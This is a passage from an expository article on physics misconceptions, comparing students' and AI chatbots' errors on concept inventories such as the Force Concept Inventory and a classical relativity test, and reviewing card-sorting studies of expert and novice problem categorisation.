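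Raw improvements are hard to compare between classes, because a class that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points. Physics educators therefore divide the improvement by the largest one the class could have made:

normalized gain = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

Here *pre* and *post* are the average percentage scores before and after the course. Hestenes and colleagues describe two classes at Arizona State that both finished at 63%. The first was a conventional course that started at 52%, so its normalized gain was 11/48, or 0.23. The second was a preparatory course for students with weaker backgrounds, which a visiting professor taught with new methods. It started at 34%, so its normalized gain was 29/66, or 0.44.

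Hake (1998) used this measure to compare 62 courses with a total of 6,542 students. The 14 traditional courses had an average normalized gain of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The other 48, which used interactive methods such as having students discuss questions in class and get immediate feedback, averaged 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Students were not randomly assigned to the courses, and enthusiastic teachers may have been more likely to try new methods, so the methods may not explain the whole difference. Even in the interactive courses, the average class made only about half of the possible improvement.

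Another question had students identify the forces on a hockey puck that slides over a frictionless surface after a kick. The right answer is gravity and the upward push of the surface. Under Newton's first law, a body keeps moving at a steady speed in a straight line unless a net force acts on it, so the puck needs no forward force. Before teaching, 41% of the Pittsburgh students left out the push of the surface, and 76% included a force in the direction of motion. After teaching, 17% left out the push and 56% included the forward force. Many students had learned to include the upward push but still included a forward force, so their answers changed but were still wrong.

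Solving standard problems doesn't seem to help much either. On a Harvard exam, Mazur found that many students could calculate the currents in a complicated circuit but could not say how the bulbs in a simpler one would change when someone closed a switch. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied Korean students who estimated they had each solved 300 to 2,900 textbook problems, about 1,500 on average. The students used formulas and mathematics without much difficulty but still had many of the well-known misconceptions, and those who had solved more problems did not understand the concepts much better. Everyone had solved at least a few hundred problems, so the study can't show whether the first hundred help.

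The results also depend heavily on who takes the test. Chrysostomou, Carleschi and colleagues (2021), in *Polarising questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, tested 353 students in six introductory courses at the University of Johannesburg, and the class averages ranged from 28% to 38%. At a Norwegian university, Persson (2018), in *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups*, found averages of 70% to 78% before teaching. The physics students there reached 86% afterward, too high for the test to separate them well. Any comparison between a model and people on this test therefore needs to specify which group of people it uses.

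### A rival theory, or fragments

Researchers agree that these errors are common but disagree about what causes them. Some think students hold a coherent theory that competes with Newton's. *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces* (McCloskey, Caramazza and Green, 1980) reports that many university students, when asked to draw the path of a ball shot out of a curved tube, drew a path that kept curving after the ball had left the tube. McCloskey later argued that people develop a theory of motion from everyday experience, and that it resembles the medieval theory of impetus, in which setting an object in motion gives it an internal force that keeps it moving and gradually runs out.

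The education researcher Andrea diSessa proposed instead that intuitive physics is "knowledge in pieces", made up of many small intuitions, such as the idea that more effort produces more result or that motion dies away. Each intuition fits many situations, so none is wrong in itself. Slightly different problems may cue different intuitions, so there is no underlying theory to replace. In *Extending Modified Module Analysis to Include Correct Responses*, Yang, Wells and colleagues (2020) quote a description of students' ideas as "coherent, context-independent, stable, and rigid" on the theory view, and "context-dependent, fluctuating, and pliable" on the pieces view.

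A single answer rarely decides between McCloskey's and diSessa's explanations. After teaching, half of the Pittsburgh students said that when a ball is thrown straight up, gravity and a steadily weakening upward force act on it as it rises, and only gravity acts on it as it falls. McCloskey could say the students believe that the ball's impetus runs out at the top. DiSessa could say that a ball moving up against gravity cues the idea that something must be pushing it, while a falling ball does not.

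Comparing answers to different questions is more informative. Two questions involve the same car pushing the same truck. After teaching, 73% of the Pittsburgh students correctly said that the forces are equal when the pair moves at a steady speed, but only 44% did when the pair speeds up. So at least 29% of the class applied the third law in the first case but not in the second. A student who simply believed the law, or that the more active vehicle pushes harder, would have given the same answer to both questions.

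This looks like evidence for fragments, but it could also reflect a consistent wrong rule. A student who believes that the two vehicles push equally hard unless something is speeding up will get the first question right and the second wrong every time. The student may be confusing the balanced forces on one vehicle at a steady speed with the equal forces that two vehicles exert on each other. Hestenes and colleagues found this confusion in interviews with graduate students. Answers that change with context may therefore follow a stable rule that the researcher has not thought of.

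### What correlations between answers can settle

Huffman and Heller (1995), in *What does the Force Concept Inventory actually measure?*, tried to settle the question with factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that the same students tend to get right or wrong together. If students' knowledge were organized into the six parts of the force concept, the questions should fall into six groups. But Stewart, Zabriskie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory*, report that Huffman and Heller found two groups among 145 high-school students and only one among 750 university students.

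In their reply, Halloun and Hestenes defended the test's design and validity and explained how to interpret its score. The 1992 paper had already warned readers not to give "great weight to individual items", because only a student who thinks in Newtonian terms gives a consistent pattern of right answers. This is a reasonable defence of the total score. The six parts describe the concept students are supposed to learn, so there is no reason to expect them in the answers of students who have not learned it. But it also implies that the scores don't measure six separate abilities. Heller and Huffman responded by urging caution in interpreting the scores.

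Later researchers had more data and better methods. Stewart and colleagues analysed 4,716 tests that students took after a course at one American university. They used item response theory, which estimates how likely a student is to answer a question correctly. In its common two-parameter form, the probability is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

where *θ* is the student's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker students. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. Stewart and colleagues extended this to several abilities per student and found that nine fitted best. But much of that structure came from the layout of the test, which has several questions about the same scenario and some near-duplicates. When they removed those, six abilities remained, and these had little to do with the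 structure of Newtonian mechanics.

These analyses score answers only as right or wrong, so they ignore which wrong answer a student chose. They can show that students' correct knowledge is poorly organized, but a student with a coherent impetus theory and a student who guesses could get the same questions wrong.

Wells, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory*, studied the wrong answers, using the same 4,716 tests and another 4,509 taken before the course. They built networks that link wrong answers the same students tend to choose. An earlier study of 143 Danish students had counted how often two answers occurred together, but this count is misleading for popular answers. If half the class chooses one wrong answer and 40% chooses another, 20% will choose both by chance. Wells and colleagues could not reproduce the Danish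 results and instead used correlations, which subtract the overlap expected by chance.

They found small groups of related answers. One contains the wrong answers to three third-law questions, about the truck hitting the car, the car pushing the truck while speeding up, and one student pushing another. In most of their results, this group did not include the question about the car and truck at a steady speed, as one would expect if students treat steady motion as a separate case. Another group contains two answers in which students say an object keeps curving after it leaves a circular path, as McCloskey also found.

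Most of the small groups stayed separate even when Wells and colleagues accepted weaker links, which suggests that students do not have one theory behind all these errors. Some of the larger groups that did form mixed unrelated questions. Wells and colleagues conclude that students have isolated wrong beliefs closely tied to the type of question, but they say their method cannot distinguish between the theories of what a misconception is. Their threshold for a link was a correlation of 0.2, which is weak, since one answer then accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other. So even within a group, many students who gave one of the wrong answers did not give the others.

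Yang and colleagues added right answers to the networks and found that some right answers grouped with wrong ones. For example, the same drawn path is the right answer to a question about a kicked puck and a wrong answer to one about a rocket with its engine on. Students who chose it for the puck also chose it for the rocket more often than their total scores would predict, so some may have been right about the puck for the wrong reason. Swackhamer's interviews with 20 students support this. Right answers for wrong reasons were fairly common, while students who had the relevant concept rarely chose a wrong answer. A score below about 80% is therefore more likely to overstate a student's understanding than to understate it.

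### How many ways people have of being wrong

The dispute over misconceptions bears directly on the potemkin argument, which needs human misunderstandings to be few and structured.

Suppose four questions on the third law each have only two plausible answers, the right one and the dominance answer. If every student follows one rule throughout, only two patterns are possible, all right or all wrong, and any one question is a keystone. If the details of each question separately cue one answer or the other, 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, patterns are possible. A student can then get any three questions right and still fail the fourth, so no set smaller than all four is a keystone. The same reasoning gives more than a billion patterns for the full inventory, which has 30 questions in its current version.

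The evidence falls between these extremes. People's errors are highly concentrated on any one question, as with the truck, but combine in many ways across questions. In the Johannesburg results on the hockey puck, for example, 63% of the 19 physics majors chose the option that lists the correct forces and adds one in the direction of motion. The 62 education students scattered their answers over all five options, and their most popular choice, with 40%, was a different one. Chrysostomou and colleagues conclude that misconceptions are easier to identify in students who know more mechanics.

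However, the misconception was about equally common in both groups. Two of the five options include a force in the direction of motion, and together they attracted 68% of the physics majors and 66% of the education students. The education students' answers were more scattered mainly because many of them also left out the upward push of the surface. These two ordinary gaps in knowledge together produced a wider range of answers than either would have alone.

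This means an examiner who knows the common misconceptions can predict which wrong answers people will give to a question about forces, but can't infer from one or two right answers that a student will get the rest right. In the terms of the potemkin argument, the set of human interpretations of mechanics, *F*<sub>h</sub>, is therefore too large for a short keystone.

### Stating the law and using it

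Students taking the Force Concept Inventory do not have to state Newton's laws. A student who gets the truck question wrong may not remember the third law, may remember it but not see that it applies, or may believe that collisions are an exception. Only the last two are knowing–doing gaps, because in the first case the student does not know the law.

Some errors come from misreading the question rather than misunderstanding the physics. Hestenes interviewed 16 beginning graduate students about the questions they had missed, and ten of the students, including five of the eight Americans, had moderate to severe difficulty with the English text. They often overlooked small words such as prepositions. Hestenes and colleagues dropped two questions from the test because students misread them more often than not.

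We can still estimate a conditional failure rate by combining results from different classes. If all the Pittsburgh students could recite the third law after teaching, as Mazur reports of students in general, the conditional failure rate was the share of wrong answers, or 40% for the collision. If only 80 of every 100 students could state the law, the rate for the collision would be between 25% and 50%. It would be 25% if the 20 who could not state the law all answered wrongly, leaving 20 wrong answers among the other 80, and 50% if all 40 wrong answers came from those 80.

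The 28% error rate for classification in the potemkin benchmark falls within this range. The concepts and question formats differ, so similar error rates don't show that the gaps are alike. But they do show that a failure rate of this size isn't, by itself, unique to machines.

Hestenes's interviews offer a little evidence that the same person can state a principle without understanding it. Only two of the 16 graduate students really understood buoyancy. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle, which says that a fluid pushes a body up with a force equal to the weight of the fluid it displaces. But they did not know that this force arises because pressure increases with depth, and some had very peculiar explanations for it. This is a failure to explain the principle, and a student might still use it correctly to work out whether something floats.

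Three of the graduate students also got a third-law question about two vehicles wrong. None could correctly draw the forces on each vehicle when Hestenes asked them to. They had trouble separating one vehicle from the other and did not realize that the law applies to every interaction. All three could recognize and correct each mistake once Hestenes's questions drew their attention to it. Either they already had most of the necessary knowledge but had not connected it with this case, or they learned it during the interview.

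## Chatbots and students on the same physics tests

Hestenes had to interview students to find out why they missed a question. Researchers who give physics tests to chatbots can ask for an explanation with every answer and repeat the same question as often as they like. Comparing the results with those of a class is harder than collecting them.

### Early results

In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) gave the Force Concept Inventory to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, describing the drawings in words because the program could read only text. It answered 18 of the 30 questions correctly. Students are known to make several of the same errors, such as answering that a moving object immediately heads in the direction of a new force, regardless of its earlier motion, and that the more active of two objects exerts the greater force.

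*ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics* (Wheeler and Scherr, 2023) describes a knowing–doing gap in ChatGPT, whose answers were consistent with an accurate understanding of the theory but often went wrong when it applied the theory to a particular case. Many of the errors matched students' misconceptions. A longer account, *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions* (Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt), includes a question about a ball that someone swings in a circle until the string breaks. ChatGPT correctly stated Newton's first law, but then gave the ball a path that curved inward because it assumed that the person was moving in a circle too.

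However, ChatGPT's errors did not follow the usual student pattern. It averaged 51% on the whole test but 88% on the four third-law questions. On the three questions about the truck and car, the Pittsburgh students scored between 44% and 73% after teaching. ChatGPT scored lowest on Newton's second law (19%) and the description of motion (23%).

West (2023), in *AI and the FCI*, also found errors that students rarely make. In one answer, the same generation of ChatGPT correctly said that a rocket speeds up when its engine fires, but added that the rocket moves in a circle. That model got 15 of 23 questions right. GPT-4, released during West's study, got 22 right, and its one wrong answer would have been correct if air resistance mattered. The student-like errors therefore came from a model that its developer improved on within months.

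These scores could partly reflect memorization, since the Force Concept Inventory had been in use for three decades. West found that a large public collection of web text, thought to be ChatGPT's main source, did not include the sites he knew might carry solutions. That makes memorization less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on screenshots of dozens of physics inventories in 35 languages. In every subject except laboratory skills, it scored higher than the average undergraduate who had taken a course. It got 81% of text-only questions right, but only 49% of those that required reading a picture.

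GPT-4o answered each question three times. When it gave two wrong answers to a question, they were the same 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four wrong options. But students don't guess randomly either. Two randomly chosen Pittsburgh students who missed the question about the truck hitting the car would have picked the same wrong option about 95% of the time. Wrong answers that match more often than guessing would produce therefore don't distinguish a model from a class of students.

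### A test the models had not seen

Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, avoided the memorization problem by using a test that was not yet online. Zamboni, Marzari and colleagues (2026) introduced this test, the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, in *A diagnostic multiple-choice questionnaire on student misconceptions about relativity in classical mechanics*. Its 21 questions are about how motion looks to different observers, such as someone on a bridge and someone on a passing boat, or someone inside a falling box. The physics is standard textbook material, but the questions, drawings and wrong answer choices were new.

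Tufino and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 and January 2026. They submitted a screenshot of each question to each model 30 times, each time as a separate query, for 1,890 answers in all. The model had to describe the picture, work through the physics and then choose a letter. The human baseline was 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento, who each took the test once.

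The table shows the average accuracy and the number of wrong answers, calculated from the published percentages. The last column shows the number of wrong answers to three questions whose drawings the models often misread.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Wrong answers out of 630 | On Q4, Q16 and Q20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 73% | 168 | 86 |
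| GPT-5.2, reasoning on high | 86% | 89 | 67 |

The students averaged 62%. PhysPort's *Classical Relativity Concept Inventory (CRCI)*, a page for physics teachers, gives their standard deviation as 4.0 questions out of 21. GPT-5.2 without reasoning averaged 15.4 correct answers, 0.6 standard deviations above the student mean, so its total would be ordinary for a student.

GPT-5.2's pattern of right and wrong answers is less typical of students. It was right every time on Q11, which only 30% of students got right, and wrong every time on Q4, which 84% of students got right. Across the 21 questions, its accuracy correlates with the students' at only about 0.2.

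The main comparison between the models is not quite fair. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning mode off because OpenAI doesn't let users set the temperature when reasoning is on, while the Gemini models had theirs on by default. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 came close to Gemini 3 Pro.

### Misread drawings and misapplied physics

Tufino and colleagues coded every answer for three kinds of error. A visual error is a wrong description of the picture. A reasoning error is a wrong use of physics, whether or not the description was right. A coordination error is a final answer choice that doesn't follow from the model's own reasoning.

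Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers contained only visual errors. Gemini 3 Pro made a few errors in physics reasoning, but only in answers where it also misdescribed the picture.

In at least 29 of its 168 wrong answers, GPT-5.2 described the picture correctly but misapplied the physics. Twelve of these were on Q17, which is about a pendulum on a rigid rod in free fall. For an observer who falls with it, gravity seems to vanish, so the rod keeps the weight moving in a circle at a steady speed. GPT-5.2 worked this out in 18 runs. In the other 12, it argued that the circular motion couldn't continue and that the weight would move in a straight line, then chose a parabola as "the closest description".

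This is the study's closest example of a knowing–doing gap, because GPT-5.2 could produce the right argument but often did not. The physics students who apply Newton's third law when a car pushes a truck at a steady speed, but not when the pair speeds up, show a similar inconsistency. However, their answers changed between two different situations, while GPT-5.2 gave different answers to the same question.

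Switching on the reasoning mode removed most of these errors. Accuracy rose from 60% to 100% on Q17. All of GPT-5.2's errors on Q21, about orbital motion, had been in the physics, and accuracy there rose from 43% to 97% at the medium setting and 93% at the high one. Accuracy on Q4 rose only from 0% to 7% and then 13%. More reasoning helps when the model has misapplied a principle, but it seems to do little when the model has misread the scene.

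Tufino and colleagues also suggest that too much reasoning can hurt performance, because accuracy on Q20 fell from 63% (19 of 30 answers) at the medium setting to 50% (15 of 30) at the high one. A drop of four answers could easily be chance.

Right answers can hide errors too. On Q15, about liquid in a container on a frictionless slope, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of 30 runs but still chose the right option every time, because the mistake affected only one of the wrong options. Swackhamer found in interviews that students also often get the right answer for the wrong reason.

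Other studies disagree about how much trouble models have with pictures. Bralin and Rebello (2026), in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, gave OpenAI's older o4-mini 1,203 textbook problems. It solved 96% of those with text alone and 79% of those with images. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, conclude from tests on 15 university problems with diagrams that newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, read diagrams accurately. At about the same time, Tufino and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro failed Q20 in 26 of 30 runs. The type of drawing may explain the difference, since many pictures in the relativity test are hand-drawn scenes in perspective.

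### One wrong answer, thirty times

In Q4, Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes on a boat moving along the river at a constant speed. Just then, a drone takes off and crosses to the other bank, also at a constant speed. The question is whether the drone's speed as seen by Alice is greater than, equal to or less than its speed as seen by Roberto, or whether this is impossible to determine without knowing the speeds.

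Call the drone's speed *v*<sub>d</sub>, the boat's speed *v*<sub>b</sub> and the angle between their directions *θ*. To find the velocity that Alice sees, we subtract the boat's velocity from the drone's, which gives a speed *v* with

*v*² = *v*<sub>d</sub>² + *v*<sub>b</sub>² − 2*v*<sub>d</sub>*v*<sub>b</sub> cos *θ*

The drawing shows the drone flying straight across the river, so *θ* is 90°, the last term is zero, and *v* is greater than *v*<sub>d</sub> whatever the speeds are. If the drone flies at 5 metres per second and the boat moves at 3, Alice sees the drone move at about 5.8 metres per second.

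GPT-5.2 chose "impossible to determine" in all 30 runs. It described the drone as flying partly in the boat's direction, and its answer is correct for that scene. For example, suppose the angle between their directions is 60°. When the boat moves at 3 metres per second, Alice sees the drone move at about 4.4, which is less than 5. When the boat moves at 6, she sees the drone move at about 5.6, which is more. The coders marked all 30 answers as having a visual error but correct physics and a final letter consistent with the reasoning.

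GPT-5.2 therefore misread the picture but applied the principle correctly. A teacher who saw a student do this would correct the misreading and probably not reteach relative motion. Hestenes and colleagues made a similar allowance for people when they dropped questions that students often misread.

One could easily check this explanation by adding to the text of Q4 that the drone flies at right angles to the river. If GPT-5.2 then answered correctly, the drawing would have been the problem. Tufino and colleagues made a similar change to the wording of Q1. The English translation used "comoving", a term with a special meaning in relativity that the original Italian lacks, and GPT-5.2 was wrong in 97% of runs. When they replaced the word with "attached", it was wrong in only 20%.

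### How concentrated the errors are

Tufino and colleagues conclude that models' errors differ in structure from students'. When a model fails, they write, it tends to settle on one distractor, while students spread their errors over several. They support this with Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a set of answers is:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of answers that went to option *i*, and options nobody chose count as zero. If every answer is the same, that option's share is 1 and the entropy is 0, because log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0. If the answers are spread equally over five options, each share is 0.2 and the entropy is −5 × 0.2 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.2, or 2.32.

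Across the 21 questions, each model's answers had significantly lower entropy than the students'. This comparison must have included right answers as well as wrong ones, because Gemini 3 Flash made no errors on 17 of the questions. A model that is right every time has zero entropy, as does one that gives the same wrong answer every time. Much of the difference may therefore be due only to the models' greater accuracy.

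*Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (Diener, Frick and Kriek, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by measuring the spread of only the wrong answers. The table compares the two ways of counting.

| Answers | Entropy of all answers | Entropy of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 0 | Not defined |
| GPT-5.2 on Q4: 100% on one wrong option | 0 | 0 |
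| Gemini 3 Pro on Q4: 40% right, 40% and 20% on two wrong options | 1.52 | 0.92 |
| Pittsburgh students on the truck and car: 60% right, 39% and 1% on two wrong options | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Equal shares on one right and four wrong options | 2.32 | 2.00 |

By the second measure, the students' errors about the truck are more concentrated than Gemini 3 Pro's errors on Q4. Such concentration is common where people share a strong misconception. Diener and colleagues gave another mechanics test to two classes in Botswana. On seven questions that few students got right, between 55% and 89% of the wrong answers matched the misconception that earlier research had linked to the question.

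The relativity test seems to have fewer such questions. Tufino and colleagues publish the most popular wrong option for each question, so we can calculate its share of the errors. It accounted for about 61% of the students' wrong answers and 84% of the models'. The models' errors were therefore more concentrated than the students' even with right answers excluded, though the entropy test alone couldn't establish this.

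### Thirty runs are not thirty students

A larger problem is that the thirty runs of GPT-5.2 show how much one system varies when it answers the same question repeatedly, while the answers of 267 students show how much people differ from each other. Even if every student in a class had a firm opinion, the class's answers would have high entropy if those opinions differed.

The right human comparison for 30 runs of a model would be one student answering the same question 30 times without remembering the earlier attempts. Nobody can run that experiment, but the students Halloun and Hestenes interviewed almost always gave the same answers they had given on the written test. A single student's errors might therefore be as concentrated as a model's.

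The counterpart to a class would be many different models, and even three are enough to show the effect. On Q4, Gemini 3 Flash was right in 28 runs and chose "impossible to determine" in two, while GPT-5.2 chose it in all 30 and Gemini 3 Pro divided its answers as in the table. The three models' entropies are 0.35, 0 and 1.52, which average 0.62. If we pool their 90 answers as though they came from one class, the entropy is 1.29, about twice that average. The extra spread comes entirely from differences between the models, since pooling doesn't change how consistent each one is.

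The spread in one model's answers also depends on temperature, a setting with no equivalent in a class of students. Answers vary less at lower temperatures. Tufino and colleagues used 0.7, while Google recommends 1.0 for the Gemini models. When the researchers repeated the Gemini test at 1.0, they found broadly similar errors.

Asking one model to play many students does not necessarily produce varied answers. In *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*, Kieser, Wulff and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to answer the Force Concept Inventory as if it belonged to different groups of students, and its answers did not vary. When the prompt assigned it a particular misconception, its answers did vary and resembled real students' answers in some respects, but in that case the differences between the "students" came from the researchers.

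### Whether models and students choose the same wrong options

The wrong option a model chooses most often is better evidence than how often it repeats that choice, because we can treat each model as one test-taker. The three models made errors on 4, 5 and 11 questions. In seven of these 20 cases, the model's most common wrong answer was also the students' most common wrong answer.

On Q10, all three models favoured the same wrong option as the students. On Q6, GPT-5.2 made four errors, all on an option that 43% of students chose. But on Q20, all three models favoured wrong option B, which at most about 5% of students can have chosen, since 53% answered correctly and 42% chose A. Gemini 3 Pro chose B in 87% of its runs.

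Seven matches out of 20 is low, because if we picked a student at random from those who missed the question in each case, we would expect about 12 to have chosen the students' most common wrong answer. The gap is clearer in the eight cases where a model was wrong in more than half of its runs. The model's most common wrong answer never matched the students' in these cases, while picking students at random would give between four and five matches. These eight cases involve only two models and five questions, so they are not independent.

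The results support a difference in pattern, at least for these models on this test. The models failed on different questions from the students, and on the questions they failed most, their most common wrong answers were usually different too. These differences can change. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro within months, got Q20 right in all 30 runs, but its score on Q4 fell from 40% to 17%. Google's update and the changed settings could both have contributed.

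Tufino and colleagues go further and conclude that the errors arise from "qualitatively different mechanisms". Their evidence is one-sided, because they coded what the models wrote about each picture but had only multiple-choice answers from the students. Some of the students who missed Q4 may have misread the drawing the same way GPT-5.2 did, since up to 7% chose "impossible to determine" or the remaining wrong option. Kortemeyer and colleagues say that trouble reading images is not typical of students, which makes it plausible that the models' errors have a different cause. To establish this, researchers would have to ask students to describe the drawings too.

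### Newer models

No one seems to have published concept-inventory results for models released since mid-2026, and researchers have moved on to harder tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) tests GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on advanced text-only problems and finds that the best models have little room left to improve on leading benchmarks. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on physics research tasks. Neither type of test includes wrong answer choices based on student misconceptions, so the results can't show whether the models' remaining errors resemble students'.

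*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) looked for a knowing–doing gap by giving each of three models five trials on tasks in worlds with altered physics. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. The researchers were most worried that a model would describe the right physics in words but calculate with the wrong physics. This did not happen in any of the 15 trials, but that is too few to show that it is rare.

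## Sorting problems by appearance or by underlying principle

To use a law, a person has to know what it says and notice that it applies to the problem. Concept inventories don't separate these two abilities, because they record only the final answer. Psychologists have studied the second by asking people to sort problems without solving them.

### Springs and ramps

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked eight advanced physics graduate students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems, typed on cards, by how similarly they would be solved. Participants could not use pencil and paper, so they could not work out the answers first.

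Most of the original cards no longer exist, but Mason and Singh (2016), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, reprint seven of the problems from the 1981 research. In one, a 2 kg block compresses a horizontal spring with a force constant of 200 newtons per metre by 15 cm. Once released, the block slides 60 cm across a table and stops, and the solver must find the coefficient of friction. Two others involve a block sliding up a ramp. In one, a 4 kg block starts up a 30° slope with 128 joules of kinetic energy, and the solver must find how far it slides if the coefficient of friction is 0.3.

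Seven of the eight undergraduates put two ramp problems together, and one explained that both were about blocks on an inclined plane. Six of the eight graduate students put one of those ramp problems with the spring problem instead, because conservation of energy solves both. The equations show what they had in common:

½*kx*² = *μmgd*

128 = *mgd* sin 30° + *μmgd* cos 30°

The first equation is for the spring and the second is for the ramp. *k* is the force constant, *x* the compression, *μ* the coefficient of friction, *m* the mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *d* the distance the block slides. The left side of each equation is the energy at the start, and the right side shows where that energy has gone when the block stops. On the table it has all gone into friction, while on the ramp some has gone into lifting the block. The coefficient of friction is about 0.19 and the distance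 up the ramp is about 4.3 metres.

The undergraduates sorted by what Chi and colleagues call surface features, such as the objects in a problem or the physics terms in its text. The deep structure of a problem is the law that solves it. The table shows the four categories that covered the most cards in each group. Each group had eight people who sorted 24 cards each, for a total of 192.

| Graduate students | Cards | Undergraduates | Cards |
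|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's second law | 36 | Angular motion | 39 |
| Energy principles | 33 | Springs | 17 |
| Momentum principles | 30 | Inclined planes | 15 |
| Angular motion | 18 | Velocity and acceleration | 11 |

The undergraduates were not sorting carelessly. Like the graduate students, they made about eight and a half piles on average and nearly reproduced their own piles when they sorted the cards again. The graduate students took longer on the first sort, 45 seconds per card compared with 30, perhaps because identifying a principle takes longer than spotting a ramp.

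### Knowing a law without seeing where it applies

Singh (2016), in *Categorization of problems to assess and improve proficiency as teachers and learners*, gives an example of how this could produce a knowing–doing gap. Teachers often explain conservation of angular momentum with a spinning skater. Under this law, *Iω* stays constant, where *ω* is the rate of spin and *I*, the moment of inertia, depends on how far the mass is from the axis. A skater who halves *I* by pulling in her arms spins twice as fast. By the same law, a star that collapses to a hundredth of its radius spins 10,000 times as fast, because its moment of inertia falls by a factor of 10,000. A student who has learned the law from the skater may still wonder what a star has to do with introductory mechanics. This is a failure of transfer, the use of something learned in one setting to solve a problem in another.

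To find out what the novices were missing, Chi and colleagues asked two experts and two novices to talk for three minutes about various kinds of problem. On inclined planes, one novice described the angle, the block and the friction in detail, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end, as something a problem might involve. The experts said when to use it. One said to use conservation of energy if the plane is smooth, and the work done by friction if it is not. Several of the novice's rules had a condition but no action to take.

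In another task, two physicists and two students with an A in mechanics described how they would approach each problem. In one problem, a block of mass *M* falls from a height *X* onto a spring. A physicist recognized conservation of energy and equated the block's potential energy at the top with the energy in the spring at its maximum compression. One student thought of two formulas, *F* = *Mg* for gravity and *F* = −*kx* for the spring, and set the forces equal.

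Both formulas are correct, but equal forces give the wrong compression. At the point where the forces balance, *x* = *Mg*/*k*, the block is still moving down. Conservation of energy gives

*Mg*(*X* + *x*) = ½*kx*²

Even if the block starts just touching the spring, so that *X* = 0, the maximum compression is 2*Mg*/*k*. The student's method therefore gives at most half the right answer.

This comes close to a knowing–doing gap in a successful student. However, Chi and colleagues didn't first check whether the student could state conservation of energy, nor did they check this in their sorting experiment. The results suggest a reason why people who can state a law fail to apply it, but they don't show how often those people fail.

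### Larger classes and less tidy results

Mason and Singh gave 25 problems to 403 students in three introductory classes, 21 graduate students, and seven professors. One class's set included the seven surviving problems. The researchers rated a category as good if it used the physics principle that solves the problem, and as poor if it used only a surface feature. They usually rated categories such as "friction" in between.

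Far fewer students sorted by surface features than in 1981. Only 18% of the 180 students in the calculus-based course made a category for ramps, compared with half of the original novices, and 73% made one for energy principles. Mason and Singh find it surprising that none of the original eight novices made an energy category, though one may have, because Chi and colleagues listed only categories that at least two people used. Even so, if 73% of students use an energy category, the chance that at most one student in a random group of eight does is less than one in a thousand.

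Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. Mason and Singh suggest that the original volunteers may have taken physics long before and forgotten it, but the 1981 paper describes them as having just finished a semester of mechanics. The two studies also used mostly different problems, and physics teaching may have changed between them, partly in response to the 1981 paper.

The students in the larger study were hardly experts, though. On average, those in the calculus-based course put 34% of the problems in good categories, and those in an algebra-based course put 19% of the same problems in good categories. The graduate students did better, but their results overlapped heavily with those of the calculus-based class and were closer to that class's results than to the professors'. If the graduate students in 1981 were similar, the original experiment compared beginners with people partway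 to expertise.

A bigger problem for the original finding is that many attempts to repeat it fail. *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012) bases this claim on an informal survey of physics education researchers, since researchers rarely publish such failures. It also describes a published example. Henry Veldhuis compared 94 introductory students with 20 professors and could draw no conclusion from a set of problems that imitated the original one. The professors sorted by principle as expected only on sets that Veldhuis built to separate principle from appearance. One of these sets used 16 problems to combine each of four laws with each of four surface features. Even on these sets, the students did not simply sort by appearance.

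Wolf and colleagues ran their own experiment with 18 professors, 23 students and 50 problems. To compare two people, *r* and *s*, they counted the pairs of problems that one had put together and the other had not:

*d*<sub>*rs*</sub> = ½ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |*X*<sub>*ij*</sub><sup>*r*</sup> − *X*<sub>*ij*</sub><sup>*s*</sup>|

Here *X*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the number of piles in which a person put both problems *i* and *j*. The factor of one half is needed because the sum counts every pair twice.

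Suppose there are four problems. Conservation of energy solves two of them, and Newton's second law solves the other two. Each pair has one spring problem and one ramp problem. The table shows how far three other ways of sorting the problems are from sorting by principle.

| Way of sorting | Piles | Distance from sorting by principle |
|---|---|---|
| By principle | Two energy problems, two force problems | 0 |
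| By appearance | Two springs, two ramps | 4 |
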